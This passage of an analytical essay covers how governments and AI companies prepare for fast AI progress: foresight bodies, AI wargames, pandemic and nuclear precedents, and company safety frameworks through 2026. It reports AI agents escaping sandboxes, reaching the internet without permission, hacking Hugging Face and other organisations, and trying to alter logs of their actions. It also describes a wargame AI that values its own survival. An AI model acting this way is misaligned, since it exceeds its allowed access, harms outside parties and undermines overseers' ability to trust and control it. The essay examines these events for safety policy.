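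Israel's commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, had more influence over legislation because he could delay a bill by requesting time. This gave ministers and members of parliament a reason to consult him early, but it also irritated them. When his five-year term ended, parliament did not appoint a successor. Hungary's ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, had a staff of lawyers and scientists and could pursue complaints from citizens. A new government with a two-thirds majority rewrote the constitution, and his office became a deputy's post with less independence.

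The two bodies with the most power to obstruct a government lost that power within a few years, while those that mainly advise have survived. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and Hungary's government weakened many other institutions as well. Still, the problem resembles the one that Jacobs and Matthews found among taxpayers. A parliament can promise to listen to future generations, but the next parliament can change its mind. John notes that this has happened to many such institutions. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, and supporters of the office later argued that the closure had harmed the country's ability to think about the long term.

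Wales went furthest in law with the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A commissioner with a budget of about £1.5 million a year checks how they do this. The commissioner can make a minister explain a decision but cannot overrule public bodies. In the most prominent case, the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the Welsh government cancelled it. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cited the cost and the environmental damage, so he might have cancelled it without her opposition. In the same year a High Court judge rejected an attempt to use the Act against a school closure and called the Act's wording deliberately vague and aspirational, so citizens may not be able to use it to get a decision reversed in court.

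Among these governments, Singapore's executive has the longest experience of official foresight. In the 1990s its civil service began writing scenarios, describing several possible futures and asking what each would require. It then failed to anticipate the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the SARS outbreak of 2003. Officials concluded that scenarios tended to extend current trends and leave out sudden breaks, so they added methods for picking up weak early signals. The same criticism applies to scenarios about a singularity, which would be a sudden break. John says the Centre for Strategic Futures has helped Singapore think about unlikely but very bad events. Singapore does not publish most of its detailed scenarios, so outsiders cannot check how often the new methods have worked.

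Singapore's ruling party has also never lost power, which makes continuity easier. The astronomer Martin Rees believes that only "an enlightened despot" could push through the measures the century needs, according to an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School. But removing elections would address only one cause of short-termism. A ruler who fears a coup can be as focused on the short term as a president who fears the voters, and organised interests would still have access to the ruler.

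John recommends research institutes like those in Finland and Singapore, along with two other reforms. Posterity impact assessments would require lawmakers to estimate a bill's effects on the future, as builders already do for effects on the environment. A British bill proposed looking 25 years ahead, but John would set no limit, because politicians could otherwise delay the costs until year 26. Futures assemblies would bring together randomly chosen citizens, who would be advised by experts and would not face election. John describes all three reforms as strongly supported by evidence. There is evidence that such bodies can serve as forums and produce information, but much less evidence that they change what governments spend or build.

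### If the future arrives within one term

All these reforms are meant to lengthen a government's planning horizon. They suit policy on pensions, soil and the climate, where officials can estimate the size of a problem that their successors will face. An intelligence explosion could happen while the present officials are still in power, in which case a longer planning horizon would help little.

Short horizons distort a decision much less when the danger is close. In the earlier example of accumulated risk, a politician who cares only about the next four years takes account of about a fifth of the 25-year risk if the annual chance is 3%. If the annual chance is 20%, the event has a 59% chance of happening within four years and a more than 99% chance within 25, so the same politician takes account of most of the risk.

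Impatience also matters less when a threat is close. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss forty years from now counts for 14% of its full value, while a loss in three years counts for 86%. Discounting would therefore not explain why a government did nothing about a likely catastrophe three years away.

A near date would affect the other causes of short-termism in different ways. Future people's lack of a vote would matter less, since the people first affected would be today's voters, although choices made during an intelligence explosion could bind later generations for a very long time. Distrust would remain, because voters who doubt that Congress can repair a bridge may not trust it to decide when AI research should stop. Organised opposition could grow stronger, because companies close to a more capable system would have more to lose from a pause. Attention could rise or fall, depending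 on whether people saw a warning they understood.

The main political obstacle is therefore what leaders believe about the risk. A president who thinks the annual chance is 20% has strong selfish reasons to act, and one who thinks it is 0.1% has almost none, even if both plan only to the next election. Under Boston's test, the second president has an excuse, because the harm is not clearly foreseeable to everyone. Earlier forecasts do not settle the matter, because experts still disagree by decades. A committee for the future could help by examining the evidence before a crisis, but it would need access to the companies' data and people who can judge AI research. Most of the bodies in the table were set up for wider questions and are guaranteed neither.

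The remaining difficulty is speed. The Finnish government reports on the future only once in each four-year term, so its report can identify which powers the government lacks but is too infrequent to warn of sudden developments. Jacobs's conditions have a similar weakness. Canada's governments could spend two years negotiating because an actuary had given them about twenty years' warning.

Findings about disasters apply only partly to a singularity. In 95% of the observations that Healy and Malhotra used, a county had suffered at least one damaging event in the three years before an election. Voters had repeated chances to learn, and governments that failed to prepare could send relief afterwards. No electorate has lived through a singularity, and if people lost control of the machines, there might be nobody able to send relief. The finding that voters overlook protection they cannot see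 seems likely to hold for AI, since it does not depend on the type of danger, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

Short-termism can also cause harm before the danger is close, because safeguards take so long to set up. If an intelligence explosion began in 2030, governments might need to act in 2026 or 2027, when many of the politicians responsible could still expect to leave office before it began. Once politicians expected it during their own term, they would have a strong reason to act but might no longer have time to build the safeguards.

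## What exercises and past shocks show about preparation

Officials who expect no time to learn during an intelligence explosion can at least rehearse for one. Armies have long used war games this way, and since 2017 researchers have adapted them to advanced AI. Players take roles such as president or chief executive, and a facilitator decides what happens as a result of their choices. Nobody can check the results against a real singularity, but past cases give some idea of how much rehearsal and foresight help. Several governments rehearsed a pandemic shortly before COVID-19, and a group of scientists predicted the nuclear arms race before anyone had tested a bomb.

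### Playing through an AI race

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed Intelligence Rising, the AI exercise with the fullest published record. Two teams play the US and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. A team divides its research effort among AI technologies and chooses two other actions of any kind, such as a treaty offer or a cyberattack. With only two actions, a government that uses its turn to try to win an election has little attention left for AI. Teams can act in secret, and all commit to their choices before the facilitator announces any results. Dice rolls decide many of the uncertain outcomes, including whether the most advanced AI is safe.

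*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. The players were therefore better informed about AI than most politicians and probably more worried about it.

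Even so, no team postponed deploying its most advanced system because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Players in charge of companies spent early turns persuading governments that safety mattered, then cut corners on it near the end. Some teams did pause earlier, before anyone had built human-level AI, and those games often avoided catastrophe. This suggests a trigger plan might work better with an early threshold, because a team that has nearly finished a system can already see what it would be giving up.

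In the few games where rival teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and at least one team with substantial research capacity usually defected. In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Chan and colleagues raise the same concern, arguing that a state has a reason to strike first if it expects a rival's small lead to become decisive.

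Governments in the game usually reacted to the previous problem. Some players were still working on disinformation when companies were close to automating most jobs. Much of this resulted from the game's design. The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted in advance, and they made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality. The games can therefore show what players do when companies are ahead, but not whether companies really outpace governments.

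The choice to deploy is better evidence, because the rules left it open. However, a player who takes a reckless gamble loses only a game, and after four or five hours may want to see how it ends. The three facilitators who judged the players' actions also helped design the game and wrote the paper with a fourth researcher. They filled in their record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and would like other teams to run similar games.

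### Starting closer to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, runs an exercise that begins at a much later stage of AI development. It is set in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person, and China has stolen a copy. According to *AI 2027*, the project has run more than 30 versions, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The project says the exercise helps its own thinking, a modest claim that is probably right.

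In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen players. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. If a round covered three months, each minute of discussion took up three days of simulated time. The AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, which was faster than actual progress in 2025. The AI's values were set by rolling dice. It was not malicious, but it would put its own survival above doing right by humanity.

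Adler admits that a real superintelligence would probably have made better plans than his. Vinge had the same trouble when writing his story. This makes the exercise less informative once the AI has overtaken the players.

The starting assumptions can also determine the outcome. In one session, the US president was unusually competent and worried about AI, and led an international pause. The human players won easily. In another, China's government was the competent and worried one, but it had less leverage over the other players, and the AIs won easily. Two sessions prove little about either country, but planners should find out who chose an exercise's starting assumptions before relying on its outcome.

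### Rehearsing the first days of a crisis

RAND runs a narrower series of exercises called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence). Players act as the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. They face a crisis that has already begun, work out what it means, and recommend a response. Rich Girven of RAND describes the series as a way to practise before a real crisis and to bring some feedback into a largely speculative field.

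*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario closest to a loss of control. Rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack, but the players do not know at first who is responsible. In four runs, players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Retaliating against China for a rogue AI's attack could start a war, whereas a government that suspected an AI might want China's help. Many players thought existing capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. They asked for quicker technical analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

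In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found over six runs that players' advice also changes with how much time they think they have. RAND's later scenarios include Cyber Surprise, which it reported on in 2026, and one on biological threats. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, which covers the biological scenario, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) list better disease surveillance, early warning and monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. All of these would be permanent capacities that would also help in an ordinary outbreak. But RAND's players only recommend a course of action, so the exercises show more about what officials would need to know than about whether their advice would work.

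Some exercises have involved people who hold real power. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials per session played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. During the exercises, negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis, and the governments depended on AI developers for information.

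In July 2026, members of two US House committees took part in an exercise led by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how they played against an AI agent that represented Beijing, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had noticed that their mostly Western players were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders, and using an AI agent was one answer to that problem. But past hacking operations may be a poor guide to what Beijing would do if it thought a rival was about to build a superintelligence.

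Also in July 2026, a real incident resembled a small part of the Robot Insurgency scenario. As Chan and colleagues recount, OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 AI agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The attack ended on 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

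RAND's players were right to worry about attribution, and the European officials were right to worry about relying on developers. A week is a long time for a president to remain uncertain. But the incident was far smaller than the attack in the scenario, so it doesn't show whether the players' proposed next steps would work.

### Cygnus and the wrong pandemic

In October 2016 the British government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in a three-day exercise called Exercise Cygnus. More than 950 people took part, including ministers, health officials and prison staff. The scenario was set in the seventh week of an outbreak that could infect half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 deaths. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and drew up 22 detailed lessons. One concern was that social care could not expand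 fast enough to look after patients discharged from overwhelmed hospitals.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, found in its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), that officials had fully carried out only eight of the 22 lessons by June 2020. Much of the work had stopped when the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, a threat that had a known date, unlike the next pandemic.

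The work officials did finish was useful. After Cygnus, they drafted emergency legislation for a pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act that Parliament passed in less than a week in March 2020. This suggests that a legislature can act very quickly when it already has a draft bill.

Finishing the other fourteen lessons would still have left a large gap in preparation, because Britain's only pandemic strategy, dating from 2011, was designed for influenza. It assumed that the government could not stop a new virus from spreading, so it focused on coping with the sick and the dead. It included little planning for mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or lockdowns. The Inquiry concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", and that ministers and advisers had not challenged the strategy enough.

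Cygnus could not expose this error because its designers shared the assumption. Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise held in February of the same year, 2016, came closer. Health officials rehearsed an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by a coronavirus. They discussed quarantine and contact tracing and asked for more work on both. The national strategy did not change, and after both exercises Britain had still never rehearsed a severe coronavirus pandemic.

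### Different amounts of warning

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, a new influenza virus brought by travellers from China made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000, about half the number who later died of COVID-19. According to the draft report of October 2019, federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, states struggled to get supplies, and the country could not make enough protective equipment for itself.

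Chinese authorities reported the cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan less than three months later. Nobody could have built a protective equipment industry in that time. Lack of time is a much weaker excuse for Britain, which had more than three years after Cygnus. It doesn't fully excuse the United States either, because the government never properly replaced the masks after the 2009 influenza pandemic depleted the national stockpile.

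South Korea had more recent experience. A traveller brought MERS into the country in 2015, and 38 people died. Parliament then strengthened the powers to trace contacts, and regulators set up a way to approve new tests in an emergency. On 17 December 2019, disease specialists held an exercise about a family who returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. Reuters' *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment* (2020) reports that the method they developed to identify the virus helped them test for COVID-19 soon afterwards. By the end of 2020, South Korea had reported about 900 deaths from COVID-19 and Britain more than 70,000.

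The exercise can explain only a little of that difference. It was useful because South Korea already had the laboratories and legal powers, and the public remembered MERS. The AI equivalent of the MERS outbreak would be an accident serious enough to frighten legislators but limited enough for institutions to recover and reform.

### Did preparedness scores predict anything?

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and Britain second. Both then had some of the highest Covid-19 death tolls among rich countries, and critics concluded that the index had measured the wrong things.

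*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another more, although trust may partly reflect other differences between countries.

Defenders of the index reply that raw comparisons are unfair to countries that count their dead properly. Suppose, with invented figures, that two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but the one with the better health system records 90% of the deaths and the other records 30%. The first appears to have done three times as badly. Older populations also die at higher rates from the same virus. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, adjusted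 for both problems and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths than expected. Several of these researchers had worked on the index, so they had a stake in the result, but their adjustments are reasonable.

Even after them, the United States did much worse than expected from its score. The two studies also measured different outcomes, so both could be right. Good laboratories may save lives on average, but having them is little guide to whether a particular president will use them. A ranking of countries by their readiness for superintelligence would have the same defect. It could include counts of inspectors and emergency powers, but it could not predict whether anyone would use them.

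### What the scientists foresaw in 1945

Leaders in 1945 could have gained good foresight about nuclear weapons by reading one short report. Seven scientists, led by the physicist James Franck, completed the Franck Report on 11 June, five weeks before the first nuclear test. They worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the secret American project to build the bomb.

Franck and his colleagues predicted that secrecy would not protect the American lead for long, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics. They thought other countries might need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and two months later. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had thought the Soviets might take as long as twenty years. The scientists also wrote that, without an international agreement, an arms race would begin in earnest no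 later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. Stalin ordered an all-out Soviet programme two weeks after Hiroshima.

In June 1945, the Franck Report urged the US government to demonstrate the atomic bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other countries. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. Within days, an official panel that included Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. No one knows whether a demonstration would have made later negotiations easier.

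### Why agreement failed

By March 1946 the US government had a serious plan for the international control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the groups that produced it, and Oppenheimer supplied much of the technical thinking. The Acheson–Lilienthal report rejected letting countries run their own nuclear plants under inspection. It reasoned that any country with such a plant would be close to having a bomb, and that inspectors would always be trying to catch a government that knew its plants better than they did.

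The report instead proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Governments and companies could continue with less dangerous uses. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If a government seized one, everybody would know at once, and other countries would have time to respond before it could build weapons. The proposal was meant to create the warning time that a trigger plan needs.

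President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would hand over its plants and knowledge in stages, and keep its bombs until the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones before setting up any system of control. He also rejected any limit on the veto.

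Baruch's plan, the American proposal, would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not making its own. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. In December the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

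Historians still argue about whether better terms would have helped. Stalin already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one, so he may never have intended to accept. In their study of the episode, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude that radical schemes can win broad support when people fear a technology, but that this support can be tenuous and cynical. Better forecasts would not have helped, because both governments understood by 1946 that an arms race was likely and each preferred it to trusting the other.

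The controls that eventually came were weaker and took much longer.

| Control | Year | Years after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency founded | 1957 | 12 |
| Partial ban on nuclear tests | 1963 | 18 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | 1970 | 25 |
| First limits on US and Soviet long-range missiles | 1972 | 27 |
| First treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles | 1987 | 42 |

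The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both sides. None of these agreements gave an international body ownership of the dangerous plants. Even the first agreement took more than eight times the 17 months needed to reach a tenfold pace in the earlier worked example.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Foresight | Time | Motive and authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain before COVID-19 | expected a severe pandemic, but of influenza | over three years after Cygnus | ministers had the authority but gave priority to a nearer deadline |
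| United States before COVID-19 | expected shortages and confusion | under three months after the draft report | federal agencies and states shared responsibility |
| South Korea before COVID-19 | had recently faced a related virus | four years after MERS | public fear of a repeat, backed by new legal powers |
| Nuclear control | scientists predicted the arms race and roughly when it would begin | four years before a second country had the bomb | no authority above the rival governments |

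Of the four cases, the need for nuclear control was the best foreseen, yet there was no agreement when it mattered most. Britain had the authority to prepare, but governments know that voters seldom reward preparation. Foresight was least useful where two rivals had to act together. This is discouraging for a joint slowdown in AI, but much less so for measures one country can take alone, such as drafting emergency laws or hiring inspectors.

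Each comparison with superhuman AI is imperfect. Influenza pandemics struck in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so planners could estimate how often to expect one, and South Korea could use one outbreak to prepare for the next. Planners would have no earlier intelligence explosion from which to estimate the frequency of such events or learn how to prepare.

Unlike a virus or a bomb, an AI system might read the government's strategy and look for a way out of containment. The OpenAI agents that tried to alter their own records are an early sign of this. Containment measures that work against a passive danger may therefore fail against one that searches for gaps.

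Bombs also depend on scarce materials and enormous plants, while a stolen AI model can be copied as quickly as its files can be transferred. The specialised chips and data centres used to train large models are more like the mines and reactors in Acheson and Lilienthal's plan. An international authority could monitor them more easily than software, though as software improved and training needed fewer chips, it would have to find smaller and smaller collections of them. Governments owned the first bombs, but private companies own the leading AI systems, and the profits they expect give them a reason to resist control. Those profits may also give negotiators more to share out.

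Officials have to deal with how fast a threat changes as well as how fast it grows. COVID-19 cases in Britain doubled every few days in March 2020, much faster than any measure of AI. But the virus itself changed slowly, and the first variant to cause serious alarm in Britain appeared only towards the end of that year. What doctors learned about how it spread stayed useful for months. The nuclear powers had years between major changes in their weapons. If AI research sped up as much as some models predict, officials might have to deal with a different kind of system every few weeks, and what they had learned about the last one might no longer apply.

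### Few runs, chosen cases and hindsight

This section includes the pandemic cases because COVID-19 happened. Without it, Cygnus would be an obscure exercise, and the diversion of its staff to Brexit might look like good management. In 2009, British officials warned that swine flu might kill as many as 65,000 people in a bad case. The government spent more than a billion pounds, much of it on vaccines and antiviral drugs. Fewer than 500 people in Britain died, and critics accused the government of overreacting. Whether stockpiling for a severe pandemic is reasonable or wasteful depends on the odds ministers faced, and we can learn very little about those odds from the outcome.

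The Franck Report also looks better in hindsight, because people remember accurate warnings. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow, who was well informed, said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued. He was wrong. A government in 1945 had no easy way to know that the Franck Report deserved more attention than Groves, although it could have asked whether Groves's twenty-year estimate depended on an assumption about Soviet uranium supplies.

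Exercises also have small samples. If all four groups in the Robot Insurgency scenario asked for faster attribution, that would still be consistent, by the usual 95% standard, with only 47% of similar groups doing so, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. The finding that players in Intelligence Rising refused to delay deployment rests on more games. If players had the option to delay in 40 independent games and never took it, the true rate of delay could still be as high as about 7%. However, the games were not independent, because the same three people ran them under much the same rules. Another hundred runs would reduce the uncertainty due to chance but not any bias in the design.

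Exercises are therefore not evidence of how likely an AI race is to end in war, but a single run can reveal a missing power or a broken procedure. If senior officials cannot say during an exercise who has the authority to shut down a data centre, that gap is real even if the scenario never happens. Cygnus ran only once and still exposed the weakness in social care.

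## What AI companies' advance commitments did in practice

Inside an AI company, it is clear who can stop a training run. Since 2023 the leading companies have also published safety frameworks describing what they will do if a model becomes dangerous in certain ways. In 2026 several models came close enough to the limits in these frameworks to test those promises.

### How a safety framework works

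A safety framework is one company's trigger plan, which names a capability, a test for it and a response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI promises stronger security and, in most cases, adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, because an insider could misuse the model or the model could act on its own.

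OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a cutoff score that, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. If the result is unclear, the company can order deeper work, such as laboratory studies. A group of company leaders then makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside experts may advise, but only the company and its board have a say in the outcome.

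The threshold for AI that does AI research is the closest to a singularity. The table also includes the September 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Threshold for automated research | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | capabilities advance at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI | risk reports with external review, but no unconditional pledge to pause |
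| OpenAI, High | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | a superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, lower | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | stronger security and a reviewed safety case |
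| Google DeepMind, upper | AI can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | still stronger security and a reviewed safety case |

If the baselines were the same, a company that had just met Anthropic's threshold would have to multiply its pace by about two and a half to meet OpenAI's numerical one. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, argues that OpenAI's threshold comes too late. At five times the normal pace, seven months contain about three years of progress. The critique also objects that OpenAI never defined a "generational improvement", the unit in which it measures the pace, and that no outside evaluator checked the self-improvement category for GPT-5.5. OpenAI can reply that its other test, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give an earlier warning, but its framework sets no score for that test.

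The critique proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's task horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. But two months of full-time work is about twenty times as long as METR's longest test tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November post by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

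### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. A later version, in force in 2025, allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place.

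Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The current version separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it will do by itself. For its own part, Anthropic publishes a safety roadmap and risk reports, and outside reviewers examine some of them. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic says it would still consider a delay if it had a significant lead, but it no longer promises to stop while others catch up or overtake it.

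Anthropic argued that if only the careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not followed with rules, and that a company could not achieve the strongest security without state help. Supporters of the rewrite added that regulators can learn from voluntary policies which measures are practical, even if a company can break those policies.

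Critics replied that Anthropic could now learn any amount about a risk and still keep training and releasing models. That seems to describe the policy accurately. In the rewrite, Anthropic kept the thresholds and improved the reporting, but removed the response that had made the policy a full trigger plan. Its reasons may still be good, since a pledge that a company would not keep under pressure gives false reassurance.

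Anthropic also revises the policy often. The July 2026 text was the ninth version in under three years and the fifth that year. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Frequent revision makes sense when the evidence changes quickly, but Anthropic can change its threshold without anyone else's agreement. The governments that revised the Montreal Protocol several times had to agree with one another.

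The removed pledge might have mattered within five months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The older policy would have required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards ready if they had, whereas the result under the new policy was a published disagreement about whether they had crossed it.

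That disagreement was hard to settle from outside. In September, Anthropic's documents for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up in the company's progress at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The documents for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. METR's range for the true speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, so even with months of access it could not be certain whether the pace had doubled.

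### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

OpenAI's commitments were tested in cybersecurity on 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

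OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first Critical model. In expert tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

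In the framework, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August it paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet new security controls. OpenAI can defend this on the wording, because it had not yet designated the model Critical, and because the promise requires it to specify safeguards, not to keep a model off the market. But OpenAI also decides when to make the designation. More than three weeks passed between the first warning and the date on which the strictest rule clearly applied.

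OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the responses to Critical capabilities were still missing. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the revision as future work. OpenAI therefore had to work out what a Critical safeguard was while building the model that needed one, a question that a trigger plan is supposed to settle beforehand.

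The safeguards were substantial. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defences, such as automated filters and closer checks on risky accounts, still had to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. In a test modelled on the July attack on Hugging Face, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran these tests and decided the results were good enough.

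The framework also has a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the framework's changes, which included this clause. OpenAI did not invoke it for Astra.

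### The pauses of 2026

The companies also slowed down several times for reasons that no threshold covered.

| Start | Company and trigger | What stopped | Length | Written threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | some training of its latest models | two weeks | no |
| 7 August | OpenAI, after tests of Astra | Astra work below the new security standard | varied by task | yes |
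| Summer | Anthropic, after its models broke into outside systems | higher-risk training | several weeks | no |
| September | OpenAI, after a model reached the internet | training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | no |
| 28 September | OpenAI, after tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | public release | still held back on 18 November | partly |
| November | Anthropic, no incident reported | initial training of its next model | at least six weeks | no |

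The first pause was narrower than the headlines suggested. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused its frontier training efforts. OpenAI said it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task, for two weeks, and only for the latest models it intended to release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

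OpenAI's framework could not have triggered that pause. Astra, the first model designated Critical, took no part in the Hugging Face attack, so the agents that did the damage ran on a model below the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt. The company had also concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest, and did not monitor every training or test run in which models used tools. Like Britain's influenza strategy, the plan was designed for a somewhat different danger.

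Anthropic's summer pause followed a similar discovery. The company reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In a 31 August post, Anthropic said it had stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their isolated test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

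OpenAI put off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. This decision is harder to classify because it followed the general rule in OpenAI's framework that safeguards must be adequate before release, but no stated score or threshold required it. The case also limits what the clean test results for GPT-6 Astra can show, because OpenAI shelved the next version less than four weeks after releasing that model.

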